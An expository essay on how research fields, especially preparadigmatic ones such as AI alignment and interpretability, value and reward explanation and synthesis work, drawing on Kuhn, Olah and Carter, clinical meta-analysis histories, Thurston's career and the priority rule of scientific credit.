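# Rewarding clarification and distillation work in research fields without settled methods

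## What distillation is, and what it means for a field to lack settled methods

Distillation is the work of making existing research easier to understand and use. It includes explaining a result, combining many results into one account, sharpening definitions and putting a known problem in a better form. It often means reworking the ideas themselves. (Machine learning researchers also use the word for an unrelated technique, training a small model to imitate a large one.) People who do distillation work sometimes say that their fields reward it less than new results. Whether they do seems to matter most in young fields, where researchers still disagree about basic concepts and what counts as a good method.

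The simplest form of distillation is exposition, which means explaining somebody's idea so that others can follow it. For example, the Alignment Forum's *Distillation & Pedagogy*, an index page on a website for research into AI alignment (roughly, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), lists a post in which two people explain in depth a research plan by another researcher, known as Davidad. Synthesis combines separate findings into one account. The same page lists a post in which three authors set out the claims and theorems of one research programme together with criticisms of them. Clarification sharpens a definition, an assumption or the statement of a problem. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) clarifies the field's own name by separating three aims that researchers pursue under it. Restatement gives known theory a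 new form and adds few or no results. A small example is the campaign to replace π with τ = 2π. A quarter turn becomes τ/4 radians instead of π/2 and every theorem stays the same, but supporters think the formulas become easier to read.

### Research debt

What builds up when nobody does this work is usually called research debt. Olah and Carter's *Research Debt* (2017) takes the idea from programmers, who speak of technical debt when a shortcut saves time now and causes trouble later. It defines research debt as "the accumulation of missing interpretive labor", where interpretive labour is the effort of getting an idea from one mind into another. The explainer can do most of this work, or can leave each reader to do it separately.

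Olah and Carter distinguish four forms of research debt. Poor exposition means an important idea has no good explanation. Undigested ideas are still rough because nobody has found the right analogies and language for them. Bad abstractions and notation persist because researchers get stuck with the first formalism anyone develops; one example is that an object with extra electrons counts as negative. Noise means there are too many papers to filter or summarise easily, and Olah and Carter think experts feel the debt mainly in this form.

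A better writer could fix poor exposition. Undigested ideas and bad notation are harder to fix, because someone has to change the idea before explaining it well. Olah and Carter therefore reject the view that distillation is only polishing. They argue that refining an idea can take as much effort and understanding as discovering it, so a field cannot leave the work to less skilled outsiders or to one textbook author, who could not rework every idea from scratch. They offer no measurements in the essay and rely on their own experience, mostly in machine learning.

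"Research Debt" treats debt as a normal stage for a young idea, like a prototype in engineering. The trouble starts when researchers publish the idea at that stage and move on.

### Fields before and after a shared paradigm

How much of this unfinished work a field can tolerate depends on what its members already share. Researchers still cite the historian Thomas Kuhn's account of this in *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Kuhn used the word paradigm for a scientific achievement that a community accepts as the model for its further work, including the concepts, methods and instruments that come with it. The achievement must be impressive enough to draw a lasting group of researchers away from rival approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. A field is preparadigmatic when it has competing schools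 and no such shared model.

Kuhn's first example is optics before Newton. One school held that light consisted of particles coming off objects. Another thought it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and a third thought it was an interaction of the medium with something the eye sent out. Each school emphasized the observations its own theory explained best and dealt with the others ad hoc. A writer on optics therefore could not take any shared beliefs for granted and "felt forced to build his field anew from its foundations". In the resulting books, writers argued with the other schools as much as they described nature.

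Research on electricity in the early eighteenth century looked similar, with almost as many theories as there were important experimenters. Kuhn notes that most of these people read one another's work, yet their theories had no more than a family resemblance, so a lack of communication was only part of the problem. They also didn't agree on which facts mattered. Without such agreement, Kuhn writes, all facts seem about equally relevant, and researchers collect them almost at random. Hardly any of the early compilations on electricity mention that chaff, once drawn to a rubbed glass rod, bounces off again. This was electrical repulsion, but it looked mechanical to the compilers.

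Benjamin Franklin's theory gave electricians a common starting point some time between 1740 and 1780, so they could stop what Kuhn calls the "constant reiteration of fundamentals". Textbook writers took over starting from first principles and justifying each concept, while researchers began where the textbook ended and wrote brief articles that only their colleagues could read. This division of labour also shapes training. Later in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn observes that natural science students rely mainly on textbooks until their third or fourth year of graduate work. Students of philosophy or social science read original works much earlier, meet several incompatible solutions to the same problems, and have to judge between them without much help.

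If Kuhn is right, explanation should matter more in a preparadigmatic field than in a mature one, though he does not draw that conclusion himself. Readers in a mature science share the author's training and can fill in what a short paper leaves out. Where schools compete, a reader from another school fills the gaps with the wrong assumptions or cannot fill them at all, and has no textbook to consult. Newcomers have to piece together several bodies of theory from the original works, and nobody has the job of comparing the schools' assumptions.

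But explanations in a field without settled methods probably go out of date faster. A textbook stays useful for about as long as its paradigm lasts. An explanation written in one school's terms loses its readers if that school dies out, and Kuhn says the profession simply ignores the work of those who cling to the older view. He also holds that nobody can interpret a collection of facts without some prior belief about which of them matter, so a synthesis of an unsettled field is likely to take a side even when its author means to be neutral. Clarification may last longer, because a distinction between two meanings of a word can stay useful after both of the theories that used the word are gone.

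Kuhn writes that in a mature science, a scientist who produces a book is more likely to harm their professional reputation than to help it, whereas in the preparadigm period books were an ordinary form of professional achievement. Taken at face value, this means that settled fields look down on exposition, which conflicts with the idea that unsettled fields are the ones that neglect explanation. However, he gives no figures, and the books he has in mind, such as Franklin's on electricity, set out foundations because their authors were arguing for their own theories. His remark does not show how preparadigmatic fields treat careful explanation of somebody else's theory.

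### AI alignment and the dispute over whether it has a paradigm

People now raise these questions most directly in AI alignment, where researchers try to ensure that AI systems do what people want. The term "AI alignment" came into use around 2016 among people who worried that very capable future systems would pursue goals of their own and escape human control, and others have since adopted it for other purposes. Jha and colleagues distinguish three resulting ideals. Under "task reliability", a system is aligned if it does what its users or developers want. Under "social judiciousness", a system is misaligned if its outputs create or worsen undesirable trends in society. Under "takeover avoidance", which mainly concerns future systems more intelligent than people, a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world.

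These ideals can conflict. Someone worried about misinformation will want language models to make fewer confident false statements, but someone worried about takeover may object that this also makes the models more competent, and so more dangerous unless specific countermeasures come with it. So two researchers can both say they work on alignment and disagree about whether a result is progress.

Other terms are no more settled. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda meant for the whole field, notes that "control" can mean the general problem of steering AI systems or a specific set of guardrails for artificial general intelligence. It ranks work on a standard taxonomy ninth by cost-effectiveness. When the group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) polled 14 researchers and a wider, self-selected group of forum readers, respondents interpreted words such as "suffering" and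 "neglected" differently. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* concludes that confusion over terms was adding to the disagreement, though the sample is too small and unrepresentative to estimate how much.

For this reason, researchers often describe alignment as preparadigmatic. *Pre-paradigmatic*, an entry in the wiki of the research group Dovetail, defines the word as lacking any generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. The entry adds that researchers do agree on a cluster of problems they would like to find a paradigm for, and that Dovetail therefore describes many of its research problems as finding definitions or removing confusion. In a field like this, it is hard to distinguish clarifying old work from producing new work.

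Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, disputes the label for mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to work out how neural networks compute what they do. He argues that this branch has always had a paradigm, inherited from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older study of thought as the activity of networks of simple units. It took from them the idea that networks represent things, and that a representation can spread over many neurons. It also uses similar methods. Interpretability researchers look for the inputs that most excite a given unit, as Hubel and Wiesel did with brain cells in 1959, and they disable parts of a network to see what changes, as neuroscientists do with parts of brains. The standards for a contribution carried over as well. Neuroscientists reported a "Jennifer Aniston" neuron in 2005, and interpretability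 researchers reported a "Donald Trump" neuron in 2021.

Sharkey thinks interpretability was unlucky to inherit its paradigm from computational neuroscience, which has made slow progress, but researchers can be unhappy with a paradigm and still have one. He also grants that the answer depends on how the field is framed, and that interpretability could fairly be called preparadigmatic if it is seen as part of machine learning.

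Adam Shai replied that when people call the branch preparadigmatic, they probably mean that it currently has no good paradigm, and he asked what difference the classification would make to an ordinary researcher. Sharkey answered that he was not sure it made much. Another commenter, TsviBT, asked what word researchers should use instead for a field with no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter. An earlier post, *Mech interp lacks good paradigms*, had already made roughly the same complaint and borrowed Kuhn's description of near-random fact-gathering. In the comments on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, a reader with a background in neuroscience also questioned the branch's descent from neuroscience, pointing out that nearly every science disables or boosts a component to see what happens, so this parallel proves little.

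Kuhn had in effect conceded Sharkey's point in a 1969 postscript, where he wrote that the schools of the preparadigm period have paradigms too. He now thought that the nature of the paradigm changes when a field matures, and that only a mature paradigm identifies challenging puzzles, gives clues to their solution and more or less guarantees that a clever researcher will succeed. Interpretability only partly meets that test. Its recent methods have produced well-defined technical puzzles, and researchers have solved some of them. But Sharkey himself writes that those methods leave other problems open, including the lack of a satisfactory definition of a "feature", which many researchers in the branch regard as the basic unit of a network. Whatever the field is called, an author who cannot take that definition for granted is in much the same position as a writer on optics before Newton.

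Explanations can also age quickly, as Sharkey's history illustrates. He describes a first wave of work from about 2012 to 2021, when showing that networks contained any interpretable structure was a contribution in itself, and a second wave from 2022, which came to centre on a technique called sparse dictionary learning. A guide to the methods of 2021 would have missed the technique that was central by 2023. By mid-2025, Sharkey judged the second wave to be in crisis.

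### The several meanings of "mechanistic"

Even the name of this branch is unsettled. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses of "mechanistic" in research on interpretability:

- a narrow technical use, for work that identifies the causal mechanisms leading from a network's input to its output;
- a broad technical use, for any study of a model's internals;
- a narrow cultural use, for whatever comes out of one community, many of whose members arrived through concern about AI risk;
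- a broad cultural use, for all research on the interpretability of AI, and of language models especially.

The use of the term "mechanistic interpretability" changed within a few years. Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Research Debt*, coined it around 2020 to distinguish his work on image models from methods that highlight the pixels a model relies on. The contrast was clear within computer vision. The community around him then moved to language models, where other researchers had been studying internal components since about 2016, so the technical contrast largely disappeared, but the name stayed. One popular guide classed a technique as mechanistic but classed the paper it credited for that technique as non-mechanistic. Researchers in the older community later adopted the label themselves, partly because students and funders were looking for it.

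Saphra and Wiegreffe link the confusion to duplicated effort. Popular introductions to mechanistic interpretability often begin their account of the literature in 2021 or 2022, and members of the older community complain that newcomers keep rediscovering earlier tools and findings. Much of the evidence for this complaint is social media posts by members of that older community, so it shows their resentment more clearly than it shows how much work researchers repeated. But the introductions are themselves popular distillations, and they seem to have helped give newcomers a history that left out half the field.

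### Two questions about reward

When Olah and Carter wrote that research communities fail their distillers, they combined two claims that need different evidence. The first is that distillation is rewarded less than new results are, in citations, jobs, money and standing. In their view, a would-be distiller had no career path, and colleagues did not see the work as a real research contribution. The second is that distillation is rewarded less than it is worth. A field could be right to reward explainers less than discoverers if explanations are easier to produce or lose their use before many people have read them. It could also reward both equally and still give explainers too little, if a good explanation saves thousands of readers time for which nobody credits the author. Counts of citations and prizes help test the first claim, but testing the second also requires knowing what research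 loses when the explanation is missing.

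## What missing explanation costs

Olah and Carter support their account of research debt with a simple calculation. Suppose *N* researchers in a field all want to understand one another's work, and each spends *a* hours explaining their own ideas and *b* hours understanding each colleague's. Each person then spends about *a* + *bN* hours, and the whole field spends about *aN* + *bN*² hours. An author explains an idea once, however many people read it, so the total time spent explaining grows in proportion to *N*, while the total time spent reading grows with *N*².

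Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* = 50 hours a year and *b* = 3 hours. In a field of ten people, each researcher spends 50 hours explaining and about 30 reading. In a field of 1,000, explaining still takes 50 hours, but reading would take 3,000, which is more than a working year. With 500 hours a year for both tasks, a researcher could keep up with 150 colleagues, since 50 + 3 × 150 = 500. In a larger field, researchers have to leave some colleagues' work unread, usually the work furthest from their own. Olah and Carter expect researchers to specialise as a defence, and the field to fragment as research debt grows.

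Careful explanation can raise this limit by making reading quicker. If authors doubled their explaining time to 100 hours and this halved the reading time per colleague, each researcher could follow about 267 people. Suppose reading time is always inversely proportional to explaining time, so that *b* = *k*/*a* for some constant *k*. The total time per person, *a* + *kN*/*a*, is then lowest when *a* = √(*kN*), so in a field four times as large, every author should spend twice as long explaining. Authors who keep writing as people did when the field was small therefore explain too little.

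Splitting a field into separate groups saves a lot of reading at first. Ten groups of 100 people do about a tenth of the reading that one group of 1,000 would. The difficulty comes later, when somebody needs an idea from another group. The topologist William Thurston wrote in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that one specialist can often explain the solution of an important problem to another in the same subfield in minutes. The same proof takes an hour as a talk, or fills a 15- or 20-page paper that specialists need hours or days to read. Outsiders, he wrote, mostly give up on even the basic concepts of a neighbouring subfield, unless they happened to learn them as graduate students.

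The *bN*² term is an upper limit, since hardly any researchers need to understand everyone else's work, and one good review can replace many separate readings. The calculation gives a reason to explain more as a field grows, but it doesn't estimate the hours any actual field loses.

### When an explanation pays for itself

For a single explanation the comparison is simpler. Let *c* be the hours it takes to write, *N* the number of readers, *s* the hours it saves each of them, and *p* the chance that the idea is still in use when they read it. The explanation saves more time than it costs if

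*p* × *N* × *s* > *c*

Suppose an explanation takes 150 hours to write, about four weeks of full-time work, saves each reader one hour, and has an even chance of staying relevant. With 300 readers, the expected saving is 0.5 × 300 × 1 = 150 hours, so it breaks even. With 100 readers, the expected saving is 50 hours, a net loss of 100. With 10,000 readers, it is 5,000 hours, or 33 times the hours spent writing. According to *Research Debt*, Olah's average blog post has over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second saves about 28 hours, and saving each of them a minute saves nearly 1,700.

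Young fields have few readers and many ideas that will not last, which weakens the case for explanation. But the time saved per reader, *s*, is probably larger there, because readers have no textbook and little shared background. If an idea has only a one-in-five chance of lasting but the explanation saves each reader five hours, 150 readers are enough to break even, half as many as before. So the rule does not settle whether a small, fast-changing field should produce more explanation or less.

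The rule also leaves out some benefits. Readers who would never have tried to learn the idea without a good explanation save no hours, but they may gain the most. Writers sometimes find errors in an idea while trying to explain it, which helps even people who never read the explanation. The rule also leaves out the harm a misleading explanation can do. If five of the 300 readers in the first example follow a wrong lead for 50 hours each, they lose 250 hours, which is more than the other readers can expect to save. Finally, the writer bears all of *c* while readers get the savings, so an explanation can be worth writing for the field but not for its author.

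### Heart attack trials

Nobody records the hours that readers lose, but clinical trial records show other possible harms from missing synthesis. Researchers may repeat work that earlier results had made unnecessary, and patients may receive effective treatments late.

The standard example comes from *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction* (Lau and colleagues, 1992). A meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies into one estimate. In a cumulative meta-analysis, researchers recalculate that estimate each time a new study appears, so they can see afterwards when the answer first became clear. Lau and colleagues did this for 15 treatments and preventive measures for heart attacks, including intravenous streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug tested in 33 trials between 1959 and 1988.

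By 1973, the combined results of eight trials with 2,432 patients showed a statistically significant benefit. The odds of dying were about a quarter lower with the drug (odds ratio 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.92). Researchers then ran 25 more trials with another 34,542 patients, which made the estimate more precise but hardly changed it.

Meanwhile, most heart attack patients outside the trials did not get the drug. Egger and Davey Smith (1995) write in *Misleading meta-analysis* that the combined evidence became highly significant in 1977, after 15 trials. Doctors did not widely recommend clot-dissolving treatment until ten years later, after two very large trials had confirmed the benefit.

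The delay occurred even though doctors had plenty of review articles and textbook chapters explaining cardiology. The experts who wrote them had not kept up with what the trials showed when taken together. Antman and colleagues (1992), in *A comparison of results of meta-analyses of randomized control trials and recommendations of clinical experts*, compared the experts' advice with the accumulating trial results. They found that the experts often left out important advances or recommended them late, and that some continued to recommend treatments that had no effect on mortality or might be harmful.

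Researchers disagree about how much of the later research was waste. Most of the 34,542 patients were in two very large trials, GISSI, which enrolled almost 12,000 people from 1984, and ISIS-II, which enrolled more than 17,000 from 1985. Boesen and Gluud (2024), in *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction*, reanalysed the older data to find out whether those two trials were redundant. One of their objections is that researchers who test for significance after every new trial have many chances to get a false positive, so they need a stricter threshold while the total number of patients is still small. With that stricter threshold, the evidence became conclusive only with the ISAM trial in 1985, when both large trials were already under way.

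Boesen and Gluud also doubt that anyone should have combined the early trials. Eight compared streptokinase with heparin, another drug that acts on clotting, while others compared it with a placebo, glucose, albumin or no treatment. Some trials counted deaths after three weeks and others after as long as six months, and several had uncertain randomisation or no blinding. ISAM, with 1,747 patients, was the only large, blinded, placebo-controlled trial before the two very large ones, GISSI and ISIS-II. Boesen and Gluud therefore conclude that those two trials were justified. They did not register their analysis plan in advance, and they acknowledge that other reasonable choices could have given different results.

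Their paper also reports that the synthesis already existed when ISIS-II began. The trial's investigators had published combined analyses in 1982 and 1985, and in the second they concluded that the benefit was large and reliably estimated. They ran the trial anyway because meta-analysis was new and many doctors did not trust it. So at least part of the delay came from a lack of agreement about methods, which a better-written summary would probably not have fixed.

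The doctors had some reason to be cautious. Egger and Davey Smith's article is mainly about magnesium, another treatment for heart attacks. A meta-analysis of small trials had suggested that magnesium was effective, safe and simple, but a trial with about 58,000 patients then found no benefit. Researchers who relied on the meta-analysis would have skipped the large trial and given patients a useless treatment. Lau and colleagues' figure of 34,542 patients is therefore best read as an upper limit on the waste in this case.

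### Advice on how babies should sleep

The most harmful example concerns advice to parents. Before the middle of the twentieth century, mothers commonly put babies to sleep on their backs. From 1956 to 1985, editions of the paediatrician Benjamin Spock's popular book on baby care recommended the front instead. *Gender-Affirming Treatment of Gender Dysphoria in Youth*, an article that uses the episode as a warning about weak medical evidence, reports that the advice rested mainly on clinical judgment. Doctors thought that babies on their fronts were less likely to choke on vomit, cried less and were less prone to flattened heads.

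Gilbert and colleagues (2005) reviewed decades of textbook advice on infant sleeping position and combined the studies that compared sleeping position with sudden infant death. They found that the studies available by 1970 already showed roughly three times the odds of sudden death for babies who slept on their fronts rather than their backs. They estimated that a systematic review at that time might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the United Kingdom, and at least 50,000 across Europe, the United States and Australasia.

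That estimate assumes that somebody would have done the review, that doctors would have believed it, and that parents would have changed what they did. The streptokinase story is a reason to doubt that doctors would have believed it. The 1970 result was also very imprecise, with a confidence interval from just above 1 to more than 7. Changing practice also takes more than publishing evidence. Priyadarshi, Balachander and Sankar (2022) note in *Effect of sleep position in term healthy newborns* that parents around the world still vary in whether they put babies on their backs, although many guidelines now recommend it. But even if a review had prevented only a tenth of the deaths that Gilbert and colleagues estimated, it would have saved thousands of children.

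Successful exposition also caused this failure. Spock's book was clear and reached a huge number of parents. Because the explanation was harmful, the large readership, *N* in the break-even rule, made the outcome worse. Parents and doctors lacked a synthesis that checked the advice against all the available studies.

### How often new trials take account of old ones

The streptokinase and infant sleep cases are famous because they went badly, so they are weak evidence of how common such failures are. Robinson and Goodman (2011) looked for a broader measure in *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research*. They took 227 meta-analyses published in 2004, each combining at least four trials of the same treatment, which gave them 1,523 trials published between 1963 and 2004. For each trial, they counted the relevant trials published more than a year earlier and how many of those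 it cited.

The median share of earlier trials cited was 21%. A typical report cited about two, and reports did not cite more when more were available. Citing two trials is reasonable when only three exist, but when twenty exist, readers get a very partial picture of what researchers already know, and they cannot tell from the report that anything is missing.

A missing citation does not prove that researchers were unaware of an earlier trial, however. They may have known about it and left it out, or cited a review that covers it. Robinson and Goodman also relied on meta-analysts to decide which trials belonged together. The meta-analysts had hindsight, and researchers at the time might have thought they were asking a different question.

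More recent figures are better. *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) checked whether 4,003 trial reports cited any systematic review, which is a review that searches for all the studies on a question and assesses their quality. Each report appeared at least two years after the first version of a relevant review from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health research, so its authors certainly had one available. Of these reports, 43.4% cited no systematic review, but the share that cited one rose from 35.5% in 2007–2008 to 71.8% in 2020–2021.

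About 70% of psychiatry trials cited a review, compared with 26% in ophthalmology. Among trials with industry funding, 45% cited one, compared with 64% of those with other outside funding. After adjusting for other factors, Jia and colleagues found that trials in journals that explicitly told authors to cite a systematic review were not significantly more likely to do so. They suspect that the journals did not enforce the rule.

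The trials in this sample also cited Cochrane reviews less often than other systematic reviews (31% against 42%), even though a Cochrane review was always available and is generally of higher quality. Jia and colleagues suggest that some researchers miss Cochrane reviews because their titles don't include the words "systematic review", and that free access might help. If so, some of the harm attributed to missing explanations comes from explanations that exist but that readers cannot find or open.

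A review cited in a trial's final report may not have influenced the trial. Plans written before the trial starts are better evidence of influence. *The citation of relevant systematic reviews and randomised trials* examined published plans for randomised trials and found that 41% cited a systematic review or an earlier trial that had informed the design. This does not show how many of the remaining trials were redundant, since a trial can be necessary even if its plan fails to explain why. A trial that cites earlier research thoroughly can also be redundant.

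### Thurston and the emptying of foliation theory

Poor explanation may also drive people out of a field. Mathematicians often discuss this possibility using Thurston's account of his own career. He began by studying foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into thin layers. The topic was popular in the early 1970s, when he quickly proved a series of major theorems. Within a couple of years, people began to leave the field, and graduate students stopped studying it. Mathematicians told him that they were giving or receiving advice to stay away because he was leaving little for others to prove.

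Thurston did not think the subject had run out of good questions, and he gave two other explanations. The first was that he had written his papers in a conventional, formidable style that assumed background knowledge which was not standardised in the young subfield. He also included short hints that most readers found mysterious, such as the remark that a quantity named the Godbillon-Vey invariant measures the "helical wobble" of a foliation. This made the subject hard for newcomers to enter.

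His second explanation was that he had misjudged what other mathematicians wanted. He had assumed they wanted answers, in the form of powerful theorems they could use. He came to think they wanted to understand the subject themselves, and also needed theorems of their own to prove, because mathematicians give credit for theorems.

Thurston behaved differently a few years later, when he was studying three-dimensional spaces. His geometrization conjecture held that any such space can be cut in a standard way into pieces, each with one of eight types of geometry. He proved this for a large class of spaces, the Haken manifolds. Very few people could have followed the proof, because it used hyperbolic geometry, which most topologists then regarded as an obscure side branch.

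This time he focused mostly on teaching the background. He wrote notes for a graduate course and sent them every couple of months to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Groups in many places ran seminars on them. Readers told him the notes were inspiring, but also that they had spent three weeks working out the details of a single section. At a 1980 workshop, he found he could explain some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour to prepare the analysts, and for other parts it was the other way round. He was slow to publish proofs of everything he knew how to prove, which left theorems for others. He thought that by 1994 quite a number of mathematicians had a working understanding of the subject and that it was thriving. He had received almost no feedback on the papers that gave the main parts of his proof.

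The story is persuasive, but it is one participant's recollection, and Thurston had a reason to tell it. He was replying to Jaffe and Quinn, who had criticised mathematicians in *Theoretical mathematics* (1993) for claiming results without publishing full proofs, and had used his work on geometrization as an example. They wrote that for many researchers his claim had become "a roadblock rather than an inspiration". Hanna and Larvor, in *As Thurston Says?*, point out that people regularly quote the essay as the neutral wisdom of a senior mathematician, when he was defending his professional conduct against a serious accusation. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) also notes that readers often forget this context.

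Laudenbach and Papadopoulos (2019) confirm parts of the story in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics*, which draws on the memories of about a dozen colleagues, several of whom had worked in Orsay, a centre of foliation research near Paris. They agree that the field stagnated and that the Orsay foliation group disappeared, but they attribute the disappearance to Thurston having solved all the major open problems within four or five years. They also note that he called for further work in the 1976 paper that supposedly finished the subject. In that paper, he warned that his method made the resulting foliations hard to picture. Researchers have recently returned to some of the problems that interested him, which supports his view that good questions remained.

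Laudenbach and Papadopoulos also describe a case where other people supplied the missing explanation. In 1976, a mathematician brought a set of Thurston's notes on surfaces to Orsay. The notes had definitions, pictures and statements of results, but not the proofs. A seminar spent the following academic year working out the proofs, but its members could complete one step only after Thurston joined them at a meeting in 1978. They published their work as a book in 1979 and included an introduction to hyperbolic geometry, which had very few reference works at the time. Several doctoral students at Orsay and Paris in the 1980s drew on the book, the courses around it and Thurston's later notes. They took the subject with them when they found jobs elsewhere, and a seminar that two mathematicians set up in Strasbourg still runs.

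This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of explanation. Thurston had solved the main problems about foliations, whereas the full geometrization conjecture remained open and included the Poincaré conjecture, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. That alone could have attracted people. He was also better known by the time he worked on geometrization, and won the Fields Medal in 1982. Contact geometry, a related subject he worked on at the same time as foliations, is still very active in France, but it also had plenty of work left, since its higher-dimensional cases are still not well understood. The evidence does show that a field can empty while approachable questions remain. Unreadable papers plausibly contributed, but we can't tell how much from two episodes in one person's career.

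### Fields that cannot add up their results

Lau and colleagues could combine the streptokinase trials because researchers in every trial had counted deaths. Boesen and Gluud showed that even this measure was only roughly the same across trials. Researchers in a field without settled methods may have nothing comparable to count. Where they disagree about whether a result is progress at all, as in AI alignment, nobody can add up the results year by year to find when a question was settled. Even Robinson and Goodman's simpler count of citations requires agreement on which studies address the same question. In such a field, clarification has to come before synthesis because somebody must first work out which findings can be compared.

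Shared outcomes may not be enough either. Kang (2024), in *The Structure of Knowledge Diffusion in Sciences and Consequences*, used the co-authorship records of about 8.4 million biomedical researchers to estimate how closely research teams were connected. Among the trials in 1,962 Cochrane reviews, those by closely connected teams tended to agree, and more distant researchers were more likely to challenge statistically significant findings. He suggests that unwritten habits and practices that circulate among collaborators affect even randomised trials. If that is right, combining studies from a small field where most people know one another could make the results look more certain than they are.

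Errors in a synthesis are probably also harder to catch in unsettled fields. A very large trial corrected the mistake about magnesium, but where researchers disagree about what would count as a test, a misleading summary could go uncorrected for much longer, and newcomers might learn the field from it. The harm term in the break-even calculation therefore matters more in these fields, and explanations that set out the competing views are preferable to ones that combine them into a single verdict.

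Thurston's argument may apply to such fields better than the medical cases do. Hanna and Larvor think that, strictly speaking, it covers only pioneering work that the rest of the community cannot yet assess. They therefore argue against applying it to school teaching, but new research fields do a good deal of such pioneering work. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn accepted that Thurston had identified real problems with communication. They added that his analysis might suit other sciences better than mathematics, because those sciences have weaker tools for establishing that results are reliable.

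Thurston wrote in 1994 that his own proof probably had only temporary value, and that other mathematicians had needed his ways of thinking more than the proof itself. In 2002, Grigori Perelman proved the full geometrization conjecture by a different route. If Thurston's experience is typical, *p* is higher for an explanation of a field's concepts than for an explanation of its latest result. But Thurston's concepts were sound, and mathematicians could check them. A writer who explains the concepts of an unsettled field takes a bigger risk, because later researchers may throw them out.

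## How scientific credit treats explanation and new results

The writer of an explanation does all the work of producing it, so how much explanation a field produces depends partly on what writers get in return. Hardly anyone earns much money directly from a paper or a set of lecture notes. Researchers earn credit, which can later bring them jobs, grants and prizes. Much of this credit follows a custom that developed around discoveries and is poorly suited to explanation.

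### The priority rule

In 1957 the sociologist Robert Merton tried to explain why otherwise dignified scientists fought so hard over who had discovered something first. According to Rubin and Schneider's *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, his answer was that scientists think of a discovery as a kind of property, and believe that the prestige from it belongs to whoever produced it first. The prestige can take the form of a theorem named after its discoverer, a Nobel Prize, election to an academy or a place in the history books. The philosopher Michael Strevens adds a good reputation, a large office and the attention of graduate students.

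Strevens defines this custom, the priority rule, in two parts. Scientists get rewards only for what they achieve, regardless of effort or talent, and only the first discovery of a fact or procedure counts as an achievement.

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Strevens argues that the priority rule benefits society by spreading researchers across different approaches, even though it seems wasteful to give a team nothing for years of good work because it finished a week late. In a simplified example, 20 researchers choose between two approaches, at most one of which will work. Approach A has a 60% chance and approach B a 20% chance, and the people on the successful approach share the credit equally. If all 20 choose A, each can expect 0.6/20 = 3% of the credit, while anyone who moved to B alone could expect 20%. So people move until the expected shares are equal, with 15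 on A (0.6/15 = 4%) and 5 on B (0.2/5 = 4%). If the rule rewarded effort instead, all 20 could stay on A.

Strevens argues that the priority rule works especially well where any success after the first brings society little extra benefit. That is roughly true of finding a new planet, since finding it again adds only confirmation. It is often not true of explanation, because the fifth account of a difficult theorem may be the first that people outside the subfield can follow, and so may be worth more than the other four together.

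Distillation has several disadvantages under the priority rule. Credit for the result already belongs to whoever discovered it, and explaining it first brings little prestige. The benefit is also spread thinly. An explanation that saves 10,000 readers an hour each saves about five years of working time, but no single reader gains more than an hour. When those readers use the result in their own papers, they normally cite the person who proved it. Distillation is also hard to distinguish from repetition. A committee looking for new facts will not find any in a good explanation, and the better the explanation is, the more obvious its content seems afterwards.

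Some distillation is repetition. *Have we reached the beginning of the end for review papers?* (Smyth and Cunningham, 2025) cites John Ioannidis's finding that some medical meta-analyses had been repeated more than 20 times. Strevens's condition holds fairly well for a synthesis that follows a fixed method, since a second team should get more or less the same answer. It holds least well for exposition and clarification, where a later attempt can differ greatly from an earlier one.

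### When the explainer gets the discoverer's credit

Rubin and Schneider doubt that scientific communities apply the priority rule as neatly as Strevens's model assumes. Prestige comes from individual researchers rather than a central body. They hear about an idea, connect it with a name, and repeat that name to others. If most of them hear the same name first, that person gets the prestige, even if someone else had the idea first.

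This can help people who explain well. The economist Thomas Schelling is famous for a checkerboard model in which mild preferences about neighbours produce strongly segregated neighbourhoods. James Sakoda had invented such models about twenty years earlier in his dissertation, and published them in the same journal one issue before Schelling. Schelling's version was a special case of one of Sakoda's. But Schelling later wrote a book for a much wider audience and encouraged readers to try the model on a tabletop, where they could watch the pattern form. People who then discussed the model credited it to him.

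Rubin and Schneider's example from biology is a clarification, the distinction between a trait's proximate cause, such as the hormones that make a bird migrate, and its ultimate cause, such as the advantage that migration gave the bird's ancestors. Biologists call it Ernst Mayr's distinction, after an article he wrote in the 1960s, although J. Baker had drawn it in the 1930s. Even biologists who point out that Baker drew it first still call it Mayr's.

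The physics blog post *Lack of Recognition Is a Symptom, Not a Cause* (4gravitons, 2024) defends this sort of outcome. It argues that a discovery matters only if it changes what other scientists do, so whoever causes that change is more valuable than an earlier discoverer whom nobody heard. On this view, Schelling deserved much of his credit.

Schelling and Mayr got credit because people took the ideas to be theirs, so their cases are weak evidence that explaining other people's ideas brings credit. If Schelling had presented his book as an explanation of Sakoda's models, readers might have learned just as much from it and named the model after Sakoda. Explaining an idea can bring a lot of credit to someone with a claim to it, but an explainer who carefully credits someone else gives up most of that credit. The cases are also famous exceptions that Rubin and Schneider chose to make a point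 about how credit spreads, and nobody knows how many clear books about other people's ideas brought their writers no credit.

### Citations

Citations are the easiest form of credit to measure, and review articles, one type of distillation, receive many of them. Miranda and Garcia-Carpintero (2018), in *Overcitation and overrepresentation of review papers in the most cited papers*, compared reviews with ordinary research articles in the 35 largest subject categories of a major science database. On average, reviews received 2.95 times as many citations. They made up about 4% of publications from 2000 to 2015 but 21.8% of the most cited 1%, and 37% of the most cited 0.05%. About 5% of reviews received no citations, compared with 10% of articles.

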